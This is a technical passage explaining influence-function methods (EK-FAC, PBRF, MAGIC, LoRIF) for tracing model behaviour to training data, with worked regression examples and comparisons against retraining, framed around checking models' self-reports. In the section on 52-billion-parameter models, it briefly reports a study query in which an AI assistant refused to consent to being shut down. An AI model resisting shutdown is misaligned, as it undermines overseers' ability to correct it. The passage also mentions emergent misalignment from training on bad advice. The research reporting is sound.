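where α is a small constant. After enough rounds, α r_j approaches (H + λI)⁻¹**v**. Each round costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of rounds.

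Iterative solvers converge last along flat directions, so stopping one early acts like extra damping. In the regression with λ = 2 and α = 0.05, after two rounds A's self-influence is 1.998, almost its final value of 2, but B's is only 0.49, about half its final value of 1. Bao and colleagues tried LiSSA and another iterative solver, conjugate gradient, on language models, and neither produced usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

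The compute required also depends on the number of queries. With one query and a million examples, the solver can process the query's gradient once, and each example then needs only a dot product. If every text is its own query, as in many tests of self-reports, the solver must run for each text.

### Building EK-FAC

EK-FAC avoids repeated solving by fitting a simplified curvature matrix once. Thomas George and colleagues devised it in 2018, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to large language models. The simplification has several stages, and each loses some information.

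It begins by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = Σ_i J_iᵀ C_i J_i,

where J_i holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example *i* with respect to the parameters, and C_i holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This keeps the curvature of the loss but discards the curvature of the network itself, as if the outputs were linear in the parameters. In return, G has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual language-model loss are. Any positive damping then makes it invertible. For a language model, G can come from gradients alone, provided that the researcher draws the target words from the model's own predictions. Using the words that actually follow in the text gives a different matrix with worse properties.

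G is as large as the Hessian, so the next stage treats each layer separately by zeroing every entry that links two layers. This ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. Even one layer's block of G is too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

The Kronecker factors shrink that block. A layer's gradient for one token is the product of the layer's input **a** and the gradient **s** at its output, the same fact that makes gradient norms cheap to compute. The block is therefore an average over products of **aa**ᵀ and **ss**ᵀ, and K-FAC, the method on which EK-FAC builds, replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

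G_layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The two factors together have 285 million entries, and inverting each factor separately is enough to invert their product.

This step ignores whether large inputs and large output gradients occur on the same tokens. Suppose a layer has one input, *a*, and one output, whose gradient is *s*. If *a*² and *s*² are both 4 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest, the true average of *a*²*s*² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages and gives 2 × 2 = 4. If *a*² is instead 4 where *s*² is 0, and 0 where *s*² is 4, the true average is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

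EK-FAC, where the E stands for "eigenvalue-corrected", repairs part of this loss. It keeps the directions that the Kronecker factors define but remeasures the average squared gradient along each one. In the layer with one weight, this recovers 8 and 0. EK-FAC still omits any correlation between different directions.

The correction is particularly useful for text, where a sequence's gradient is the sum of contributions from many tokens. For 512 tokens, the square of that sum is on average 512 times the square of one token's contribution if the contributions are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. The contributions are likely to be closer to identical along some directions, such as those related to a text's topic, than along others. Grosse and colleagues fitted the Kronecker factors as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvature along each direction with whole-sequence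 gradients.

With damping added, the influence becomes a simple sum,

influence(z, q) ≈ Σ_i q_i z_i / (Λ_i + λ),

where q_i and z_i are the two gradients' components along direction *i*, and Λ_i is the measured curvature there. Self-influence is the squared gradient norm with each direction divided by its damped curvature. Damping discards the differences among directions whose curvature is far below λ.

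Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the mean curvature in each layer. The regression is linear and has a single layer, so the earlier stages lose no accuracy. Their rule would set λ to 0.9 there, giving self-influences of 2.13 for A and 1.38 for B.

### Models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They treated the attention layers as fixed and computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. For the largest models, they also split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

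Once they had fitted the curvature, computing the gradients of the training texts took the most compute. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences for most queries and reused each gradient across many queries. A tester with a few hundred texts would not have this problem.

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence came from a story in which the computer Hal talks with the crew about being left behind. Plausible matches like this are weak evidence that a text caused the answer. Some of the highest-scoring sequences looked irrelevant, with nearly all their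 influence concentrated in a few tokens, and Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether these were errors.

The estimated effects of single texts were small. An influence of 0.1 means one more copy of a text would make the query's answer about 10% more likely, and higher values were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A model that rates single pretraining texts from 1 to 10 would therefore mostly rank very small effects on any given answer.

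These scores describe the pretrained model, whereas the model that answers a question about its own learning has usually had further training. Bao and colleagues extended the formula to cover both stages. They treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters, which leads to

∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

The subscripts refer to the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and α is the strength of the penalty. The expression first estimates how removing *z* would move the pretrained parameters, then how much of that shift would remain after fine-tuning. In the paper's test of tracing facts to their sources, it outperformed the single-stage formula. The derivation adds the penalty, but ordinary fine-tuning does not include it.

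Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), measuring correlations over 500 training examples at a time. They did not use retraining because it would have taken too much computation and they considered it a poor match for what influence functions approximate. On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in a fraction of the computing time, and both did better than the plain gradient product. The scores for the 52-billion-parameter model assume that this accuracy carries over to a model more than sixty times larger.

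### What damped influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, introduced the PBRF to describe what the damped formula estimates in a network that has many minima and has not finished training. It starts from the trained parameters θˢ and adjusts them to make the model worse on the removed example, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were:

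θ_PBRF = argmin_θ [ Σ_i D_i(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖² ].

Setting ε = 1 corresponds to full removal. The last term is the damping, which here appears as a penalty on distance. The first term measures how far the predictions on the training data have shifted. Let *y* be the new output on example *i*, *y*ˢ the old one and ℓ_i the loss as a function of the output. Then D_i is the Bregman divergence

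D_i = ℓ_i(y) − ℓ_i(yˢ) − ∇ℓ_i(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

For squared error, this is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own old predictions instead of the real targets, so the trained model is optimal for this objective at ε = 0 even if training stopped early. The derivative of the solution with respect to ε at that point is (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), which is the damped influence function computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

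An influence estimate can match the PBRF without matching retraining, because the PBRF differs from training again without the example in three ways. Retraining starts from the beginning and may end at a different minimum. It also has no penalty for moving away from the old parameters. If the tester instead continues training from the old parameters without the example, the model also changes because it trains for longer. Bae and colleagues consider this last difference an advantage of influence functions, since the effect of extra training has nothing to do with the example.

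The regression shows how much the penalty alone can matter. With λ = 0, the PBRF equals retraining exactly. With λ = 2, it moves *w*₁ to 1.07 and *w*₂ to 1.33, where retraining moves them to 1 and 0:

| Increase in the example's own loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, λ = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PBRF, λ = 2 | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Retraining without the example | 3.5 | 6 |

The influence function and the PBRF both rank A first, but retraining ranks B first. Validating the influence scores against the PBRF would therefore confirm their order, even though that order is wrong for removal. The gap can be much wider in neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that influence scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF on handwritten digits, but close to zero with retraining from scratch.

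One advantage of the PBRF as a reference for self-reports is that it concerns the particular model that gives the rating. It measures how far that model would have to change to undo its fit to a text, with everything else held nearly constant. The tester can't use it to learn what the model would have become without training on the text. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as a wholesale reorganization of the model's internal representations.

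### The limit of a long training run

A result from 2025 supports influence functions without assuming a single minimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. Let r_t be the rate at which the parameters after *t* steps change as *z* loses weight. For gradient descent on the whole dataset,

r_{t+1} = (I − η H_t) r_t + η ∇L(z, θ_t).

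The first part carries forward the effect of earlier steps, reduced by the curvature, and the second adds the effect of leaving *z* out of the current step. If the parameters converge, *r* converges to the influence function, which is the solution of H*r* = ∇L(z, θ).

In the regression, suppose training starts at the fitted weights and continues on the total loss with a learning rate of 0.01. After 50 steps, A's estimated self-influence has reached its limit of 2.25, while B's has reached only 1.27 of its eventual 2. A short run, like damping, reduces the scores of examples that act on flat directions.

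Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this convergence also holds for nonconvex losses and random batches. Their theorem requires smooth losses, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, a run that approaches a local minimum fast enough, and an example whose gradient has no component along perfectly flat directions at the minimum. Under these conditions, *r* converges to the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches, plus a part along the flat directions. That part depends on the history of the run. If the run approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, *r* should grow without limit.

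The theorem was tested on the small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the correlation between the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached about 90%, and it was higher for smaller learning rates. The omitted part made almost no difference to the predictions.

The theorem refutes the objection that influence functions make sense only for convex problems, but it doesn't justify using them on a language model whose training stops long before it reaches a minimum. It also compares one derivative with another, so it doesn't show how well either predicts the effect of removing an example completely.

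### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* computes the unrolled derivative exactly, for the optimizer and sequence of batches used in training. It trains the model with all randomness fixed, then works backwards from the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each step it reloads the saved state and batch, records how the query's loss depends on the weight of each example in the batch, and propagates the gradient to the previous step. Summing the recorded values for each training example over all steps gives its score. The technique for doing this without storing every state comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

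*MAGIC* removed a random 1% of the instruction data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, an open language model, and retrained it. The rank correlation between the method's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, did no better than guessing. The method was less accurate when the paper removed as much as 20% of the data, because it still extrapolates from a slope. For the same reason, it would not fix the error in the regression. After training to convergence, it would give A 2.25 and B 2, like the undamped influence function.

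TRAK and TrackStar are projection methods. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to a short list of numbers, which roughly preserves the products between gradients and makes it possible to store and search millions of them. SOURCE, another alternative, divides the run into a few segments and treats curvature and gradients as constant within each. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retraining it 400 times on altered data, and computing the LDS for 50 queries:

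| Method | What it needs | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One pass back through the whole run for each query | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Curvature estimates at several checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One curvature estimate and one gradient per example | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One compressed gradient per example, reusable for new queries | 0.184 |

The comparison favors MAGIC because MAGIC is designed to predict how one particular run would have gone, while EK-FAC approximates a local adjustment of the final model. The LDS also tests sums over many examples, so 0.257 doesn't measure how accurate EK-FAC's score is for a single text. Even so, the gap is so large that EK-FAC looks like a poor substitute for retraining in this setting.

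MAGIC has also worked on a larger model. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection chosen for hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those answers by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

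### What MAGIC costs for a set of self-reports

For each query, MAGIC uses three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single query on a small image classifier took about 15 minutes on one processor with MAGIC, and EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

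A test of self-reports can easily reach that number. If the tester scores 200 texts and each text is its own query, MAGIC needs the equivalent of 600 to 1,000 training runs. Retraining once without each text, with the same seed, takes 200 runs and measures the effect of removal directly. MAGIC saves computation only when many texts share a query, such as the average loss on one set of questions.

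*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for large sets of queries. A single pass back through training can measure any weighted combination of queries, so the method measures a few well-chosen combinations and estimates each query's scores from those. The paper proposes two rules for choosing the combinations: one favours queries with large total influence, and the other treats all queries equally. Each rule beat the available alternatives on its intended goal, for an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. Neither goal focuses on each text's influence on itself, so a tester who needs only those values would have to check them separately.

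Long training runs are a more basic obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards, the sensitivity grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, which is more than the usual 32-bit format can represent, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the sensitivity at each step made all the scores finite, but they were still inaccurate, with an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds.

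The method worked again over short stretches. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the data from four 100-step stretches in a 152-million-parameter model, and the median LDS was at least 0.86 in every one. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps gave an LDS of −0.08, although the batches were also smaller. *MAGIC* requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a slightly larger effect. It suggests training for a few hundred steps before the measured part of the run begins, so the data from those early steps get no scores.

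Scores that were accurate for one run did not carry over to another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. A tester therefore needs scores from the run that produced the model giving the self-report. Patterns for whole types of data were more stable, with worked arithmetic examples overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run.

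MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states of training, but the developers of many open models, such as Llama and Qwen, release only the final parameters. Someone testing these models can still apply MAGIC to fine-tuning that they run themselves. For pretraining texts, they need a method that works from a single checkpoint, such as EK-FAC.

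## Checking influence estimates in deep networks

Koh and Liang showed that influence functions could predict the effect of retraining a deep network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result held for larger networks. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the trained parameters, and compared the change in a test example's loss with the influence estimate.

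### From Iris to ImageNet

The first test used Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, and a network small enough that its exact Hessian could be computed. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.508. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, as damping does, but it is part of the training loss and so affects the retrained model as well as the estimate.

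Influence estimates were less accurate in larger networks. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell considerably when the network had eight layers. The highest curvature of the loss rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that higher curvature makes the first-order extrapolation less accurate. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

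They then tested image classifiers, listed here roughly from shallow to deep. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. These are the rank correlations with weight decay:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
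| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removed training images. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 40 items vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. The difference between the smallest network and ResNet50 is therefore clear, but many smaller differences could be chance. Weight decay did not always help. Without it, the correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image fell from 0.69 to 0.09 in LeNet but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in ResNet18.

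The 40 removed images had the highest influence scores, which probably made the results look better. In the small digit network, Basu and colleagues also removed images from around the 30th percentile of the scores, and the correlations were much lower. Most texts in a test of self-reports will be ordinary examples like these rather than top-scoring ones. For the top-scoring images in the same network, the correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92.

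Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and picked two test images at random. For each test image, they removed the 50 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The correlation between the estimated influence and the measured change in loss was below 0.15 for both test images. When they gave the original network two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The network was still changing so much that the effect of removing one image was hard to detect.

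The retrained networks also differed widely from one another. No method can predict a reference that is mostly noise, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence against influence functions.

### Was the validation at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

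Their experiment did not exactly repeat the earlier one, however, because they retrained only the last layer after removing an example and computed influence only for that layer's parameters. With the other layers fixed, training the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem however deep the network is, so a harmful effect of depth would be harder to detect. On handwritten digits, their results agreed with the earlier ones. Only the smallest network had a significant correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

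Epifano and colleagues also questioned retraining as a reference. When they retrained, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on digits, which suggests that the digits network had left the minimum where it started. An influence function describes only the area around that minimum. If the network leaves that area, the measured effect of removing an example depends on when retraining stops.

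Epifano and colleagues also objected to rank correlation. They showed two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates matched the true effects apart from their scale, and in the other, many estimates were far off. This matters less for self-reports, where a tester uses only the order of the ratings, than for measuring how large an effect is. Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because of the flaws in validation, it is unclear how accurate influence functions are in large networks.

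### Splitting the gap into five parts

Bae and colleagues, who introduced the PBRF, measured where the disagreement comes from. They began with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence estimate:

| Change to the procedure | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of the original starting weights | Warm-start gap |
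| Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| Replace the real targets with the model's own predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network and loss with local approximations | Linearization error |
| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they reflect differences in the question being answered. They measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data, using 20 randomly removed examples in each setting. The three gaps dominated on every type of neural network task, from regression to language modelling, and in most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest part in a two-layer transformer language model that they trained for only ten passes. In logistic regression, which has a single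 minimum, all five parts were small.

In the regression with six examples, the difference between the influence estimate and retraining can be split exactly. The regression has one minimum, training has reached it and the solution is exact, so the difference consists only of a proximity gap and a linearization error. With a damping of 2, the proximity gap is 4.44 for B and 0.56 for A, and the linearization error is 0.56 for B and 0.94 for A. Most of the difference therefore comes from the penalty for B and from extrapolation for A.

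Retraining from the trained parameters instead of from scratch improved the agreement in only some networks. In the five networks trained on digits, the estimates had almost no correlation with retraining from scratch, and their rank correlations with retraining from the trained parameters were 0.58, 0.35, 0.25, 0.09 and −0.51. Most of these are lower than the correlations that Basu and colleagues found for digits, perhaps partly because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones.

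Depth had no strong relation to any of the five parts. Wider networks had less linearization error, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. More damping reduced both linearization error and solver error but widened the proximity gap. Heavy damping therefore brings influence estimates closer to the quantity they approximate, but moves that quantity further from the effect of removing the example.

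### Poor results on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues, who are a separate team from LoRIF's developers, fine-tuned two open language models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In one test they mixed harmful examples into the training data, gave the model harmful queries, and checked whether the training example with the highest influence was harmful.

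When half the data was harmful, the three influence methods were right for 82.5% to 95% of queries. With 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, their accuracy was 0.1% to 7.3% on Llama2 and 10% to 21.2% on Mistral. A random choice would have been right 8% of the time. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations was right at least 96% of the time. The influence methods did better on arithmetic problems, matching at least 94% of queries to a training problem of the same type.

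The 2024 study offers three explanations:

- With LoRA, the Hessian tends to have few directions of substantial curvature, so even slight damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The score then reduces to a plain gradient product.
- It is uncertain when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence methods was unstable across checkpoints.
- Influence functions are based on changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters equally far, but the rate of harmful answers was 91% after the first and below 1% after the second.

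The third explanation is the weakest, because two parameter changes of equal length can point in different directions, and the influence formula accounts for direction by multiplying the change by the query's gradient. Against the first explanation, most of the gradients may lie in the few curved directions. The LoRIF paper tested plain products of compressed gradients from GPT-2, which scored an LDS of 0.058. LoGRA, which LoRIF builds on, adds a curvature correction to gradients compressed to the same size, and it scored 0.312. EK-FAC, which the 2024 study did not test, scored 0.394. Curvature clearly mattered in these tests, so the near-identical results with and without it on Llama2 and Mistral may be due to the particular solver and damping.

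Category membership is also a flawed measure of influence, since a training example can belong to the same category as the query without having influenced the answer much. Paulo and colleagues showed this in their work on emergent misalignment by training a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. They measured how often a score ranks a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, did so 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering by EK-FAC scores was at least as effective as filtering by WildGuard scores at changing the rate of misaligned answers after retraining.

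In a retraining test in the 2024 study, Li and colleagues trained new models on the examples that each method selected. On tasks about emotions and grammar, the selections based on internal representations produced better models, so labels alone do not explain the influence methods' failure on these tasks.

### Looking for a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues made sure they knew which training data had taught the property they wanted to trace. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a chosen property, such as the correct use of reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself"). They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

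To focus on the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of the query minus their influence on the incorrect version. The best shares for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and for a second model trained on Wikipedia, were:

| Property | Share of the top ten that has it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
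| Reflexive pronouns | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

BM25, which searches by shared words, did better on reflexive pronouns, where all ten sentences had the property. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity without curvature was weakest overall.

A high-scoring sentence without the property may still support it indirectly. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" fits "the boy", and many other high-scoring sentences gave this kind of support. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. They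 did not retrain without the high-scoring sentences, so they can't distinguish indirect support from error. They also used only one seed for each model.

Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on questions about the facts by only three to four percentage points, so the models could apparently answer most of them from other evidence. This is another reason not to judge a self-report by whether the text states the fact.

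Whether the subtraction is needed matters to testers who have only one version of each query. The correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking for quantifiers, questions and facts, but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore".

### Better curvature estimates

Bae and colleagues found a small solver error, but they used an iterative solver, which avoids the simplifications of EK-FAC. Better curvature estimates may therefore still be useful. ASTRA, a method by Wang and colleagues, combines an iterative solver with EK-FAC. It starts with the EK-FAC answer, multiplies it by the actual damped curvature, and subtracts the product from the gradient. It then applies the EK-FAC inverse to the difference and adds the result to the starting answer.

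Suppose the damped curvature in some direction is 6, EK-FAC estimates it as 8, and the gradient there is 1. The correct answer is 1/6, or about 0.167, but the first answer is 1/8, or 0.125. Multiplying 0.125 by the damped curvature gives 0.75, which is 0.25 less than the gradient. Adding a correction of 0.25/8 gives a second answer of about 0.156, and repeating the step gives a third of about 0.164. In practice, ASTRA needed hundreds of iterations.

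ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings and often rose to 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over models trained with different seeds. For a convolutional network, the averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's disagreement with retraining there came from an inaccurate calculation, not from the two methods measuring different things.

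Wang and colleagues also split the calculation by curvature and found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good estimates. Stopping a solver early suppresses these directions, so two teams using the same formula and model can get scores of very different quality if one stops its solver earlier.

### One text at a time

In the LoRIF paper, Li and colleagues tested single-text scores directly. They trained GPT2-small for three passes on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text, then repeated the training with one randomly chosen sequence removed, for 50 different removals. They used the same 50 random seeds for the full set and for each removal, which made 2,550 runs in total. The queries were 487 other sequences.

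For each query, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the influence scores over the 50 models trained on all the data. They then computed the rank correlation across the 50 removed sequences, and averaged it over the queries:

| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

The scores contain some information about individual sequences, but not much. If the scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.4 means the scores put two randomly chosen sequences in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

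The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of queries. All the queries share the same 50 removed sequences, so a different 50 could shift the result by more than the intervals suggest. Averaging over 50 seeds also leaves some noise in the measured effects, which probably lowers the correlations.

Other features of the test probably made it easier than a test on a large model's pretraining data. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the training data, so removing it had a larger effect than it would have had in a big corpus. Averaging over 50 models also removed noise that a single model's score would contain. The test gives no direct evidence about self-influence, because none of the removed sequences was used as its own query.

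### Why groups give better results

The same scores look much stronger when researchers remove whole groups. In another experiment, the LoRIF team scored all 232,585 sequences of a larger Wikipedia dataset for ten queries. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring sequences for each query and retrained with three seeds. These are the average changes in the query's perplexity with LoRIF scores:

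| Share of the data removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened training, but by the same amount in both columns, so the large difference between the columns must come from which sequences were removed.

Scores that are weak guides to individual examples can still sort groups well, because averaging cancels much of the error. Suppose scores and true effects have a correlation of 0.4, both are normally distributed, and the effects add up. The highest-scoring fifth of the examples then has an average effect 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and with 1,180 examples in that group, chance would shift the average by only about 0.03. Yet about 28% of the group have a below-average effect. Someone filtering data can tolerate these errors, but someone grading a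 model's rating of one particular text can't.

The effect of removing a group is easier to predict in only some respects. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples. Basu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 between estimated and actual group effects for a ResNet18 trained on digits. The successful experiments compared the top and bottom of a ranking, which requires only that the scores be right on average.

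Paulo and colleagues, who filtered bad career advice in one such comparison, also tested the middle of the ranking. They sorted the advice by influence, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to rise with influence across the whole range, though not at every step.

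They also compared the scores of different models. Scores for the same model with new seeds had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering the data for OLMo with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a smaller effect on misalignment than filtering with OLMo's own scores.

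### Checks before relying on an estimate

The check that takes the least compute tests whether the calculation is accurate. The tester multiplies the solver's answer by the damped curvature matrix and compares the product with the original gradient. A large difference means that the solver stopped too early or that the curvature approximation is poor. The tester can do this for a few texts without retraining the network or storing the matrix.

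Next, the tester should repeat the scoring with damping ten times smaller and ten times larger. If the order of the texts changes substantially, the result depends partly on the choice of damping. The tester should also check whether ranking the texts by length, starting loss or shared words gives nearly the same order as the influence scores. If one of them does, a model could match the scores by judging only that property.

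To check convergence, the tester can train the model a little longer with nothing removed and measure how much the query losses change. If they change by more than the estimated influences, any reference based on continued training needs this run as a control. For each query, the tester subtracts the control run's loss from the loss after removal, using the same batches and number of steps in both runs.

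If the tester controls the training, they can retrain with new seeds to see how stable the scores are, though stable scores can still be wrong. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 from the bad-advice study are a useful comparison for fine-tuning.

The most informative check is to retrain without a random sample of the texts that the model will rate. The tester should choose the sample before computing any scores and use the same queries as in the self-report test. If each text will be its own query, the check must measure self-influence. The sample also has to be large enough to keep chance correlations small, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.14 for 50 texts and 0.07 for 200.

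For a large model, this check is usually practical only for a short fine-tuning run. A good result supports the scores for the fine-tuning texts, but scores for pretraining texts would need separate evidence, because the model learned from those texts much earlier and among far more data.

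## Comparing the measures on the same examples

The gradient norm, the single update, the influence function and retraining have each given a value for A and B in the regression with six examples. A third example makes the comparison clearer. It is one of the three that share A's input and have target 2, and its gradient norm equals B's. Every row concerns the example's own loss:

| Measure | A | B | Third example |
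|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in loss after one step | 2.88 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Self-influence without damping | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Rise in loss after removal | 3.5 | 6 | 0.39 |

A ranks first on every measure except removal, where B ranks first. B and the third example have equal gradient norms, but removing B raises the loss on B about 15 times as much as removing the third example raises the loss on that example.

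The order of A and B reverses because the other data constrain A's weight more than B's. A's squared gradient norm is nine times B's, but dividing by the curvature reduces that ratio to 1.1. B also has higher leverage, so removing B has a larger effect than removing A.

Adding data can restore the original order. Suppose the training set had eight more examples with B's input and target 2, the value the model already predicts. The fit would stay the same, and so would B's gradient norm and its fall in loss after one step, because neither measure depends on how many other examples teach the same thing. But removing B would raise its loss by only 0.47 instead of 6, and A would rank first on all four measures.

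### Exact measures that still disagree

The same reversal could occur among thousands of examples. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues changed the behaviour, the intervention or the training process one at a time and compared the resulting rankings. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They penalised large parameters, which gives this model's loss a single minimum, so they could calculate the effect of retraining almost exactly. For each of 1,000 query images, they ranked 1,000 training images. They also ran a smaller version with a convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

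These are the average values of Kendall's tau over three random samples of the data:

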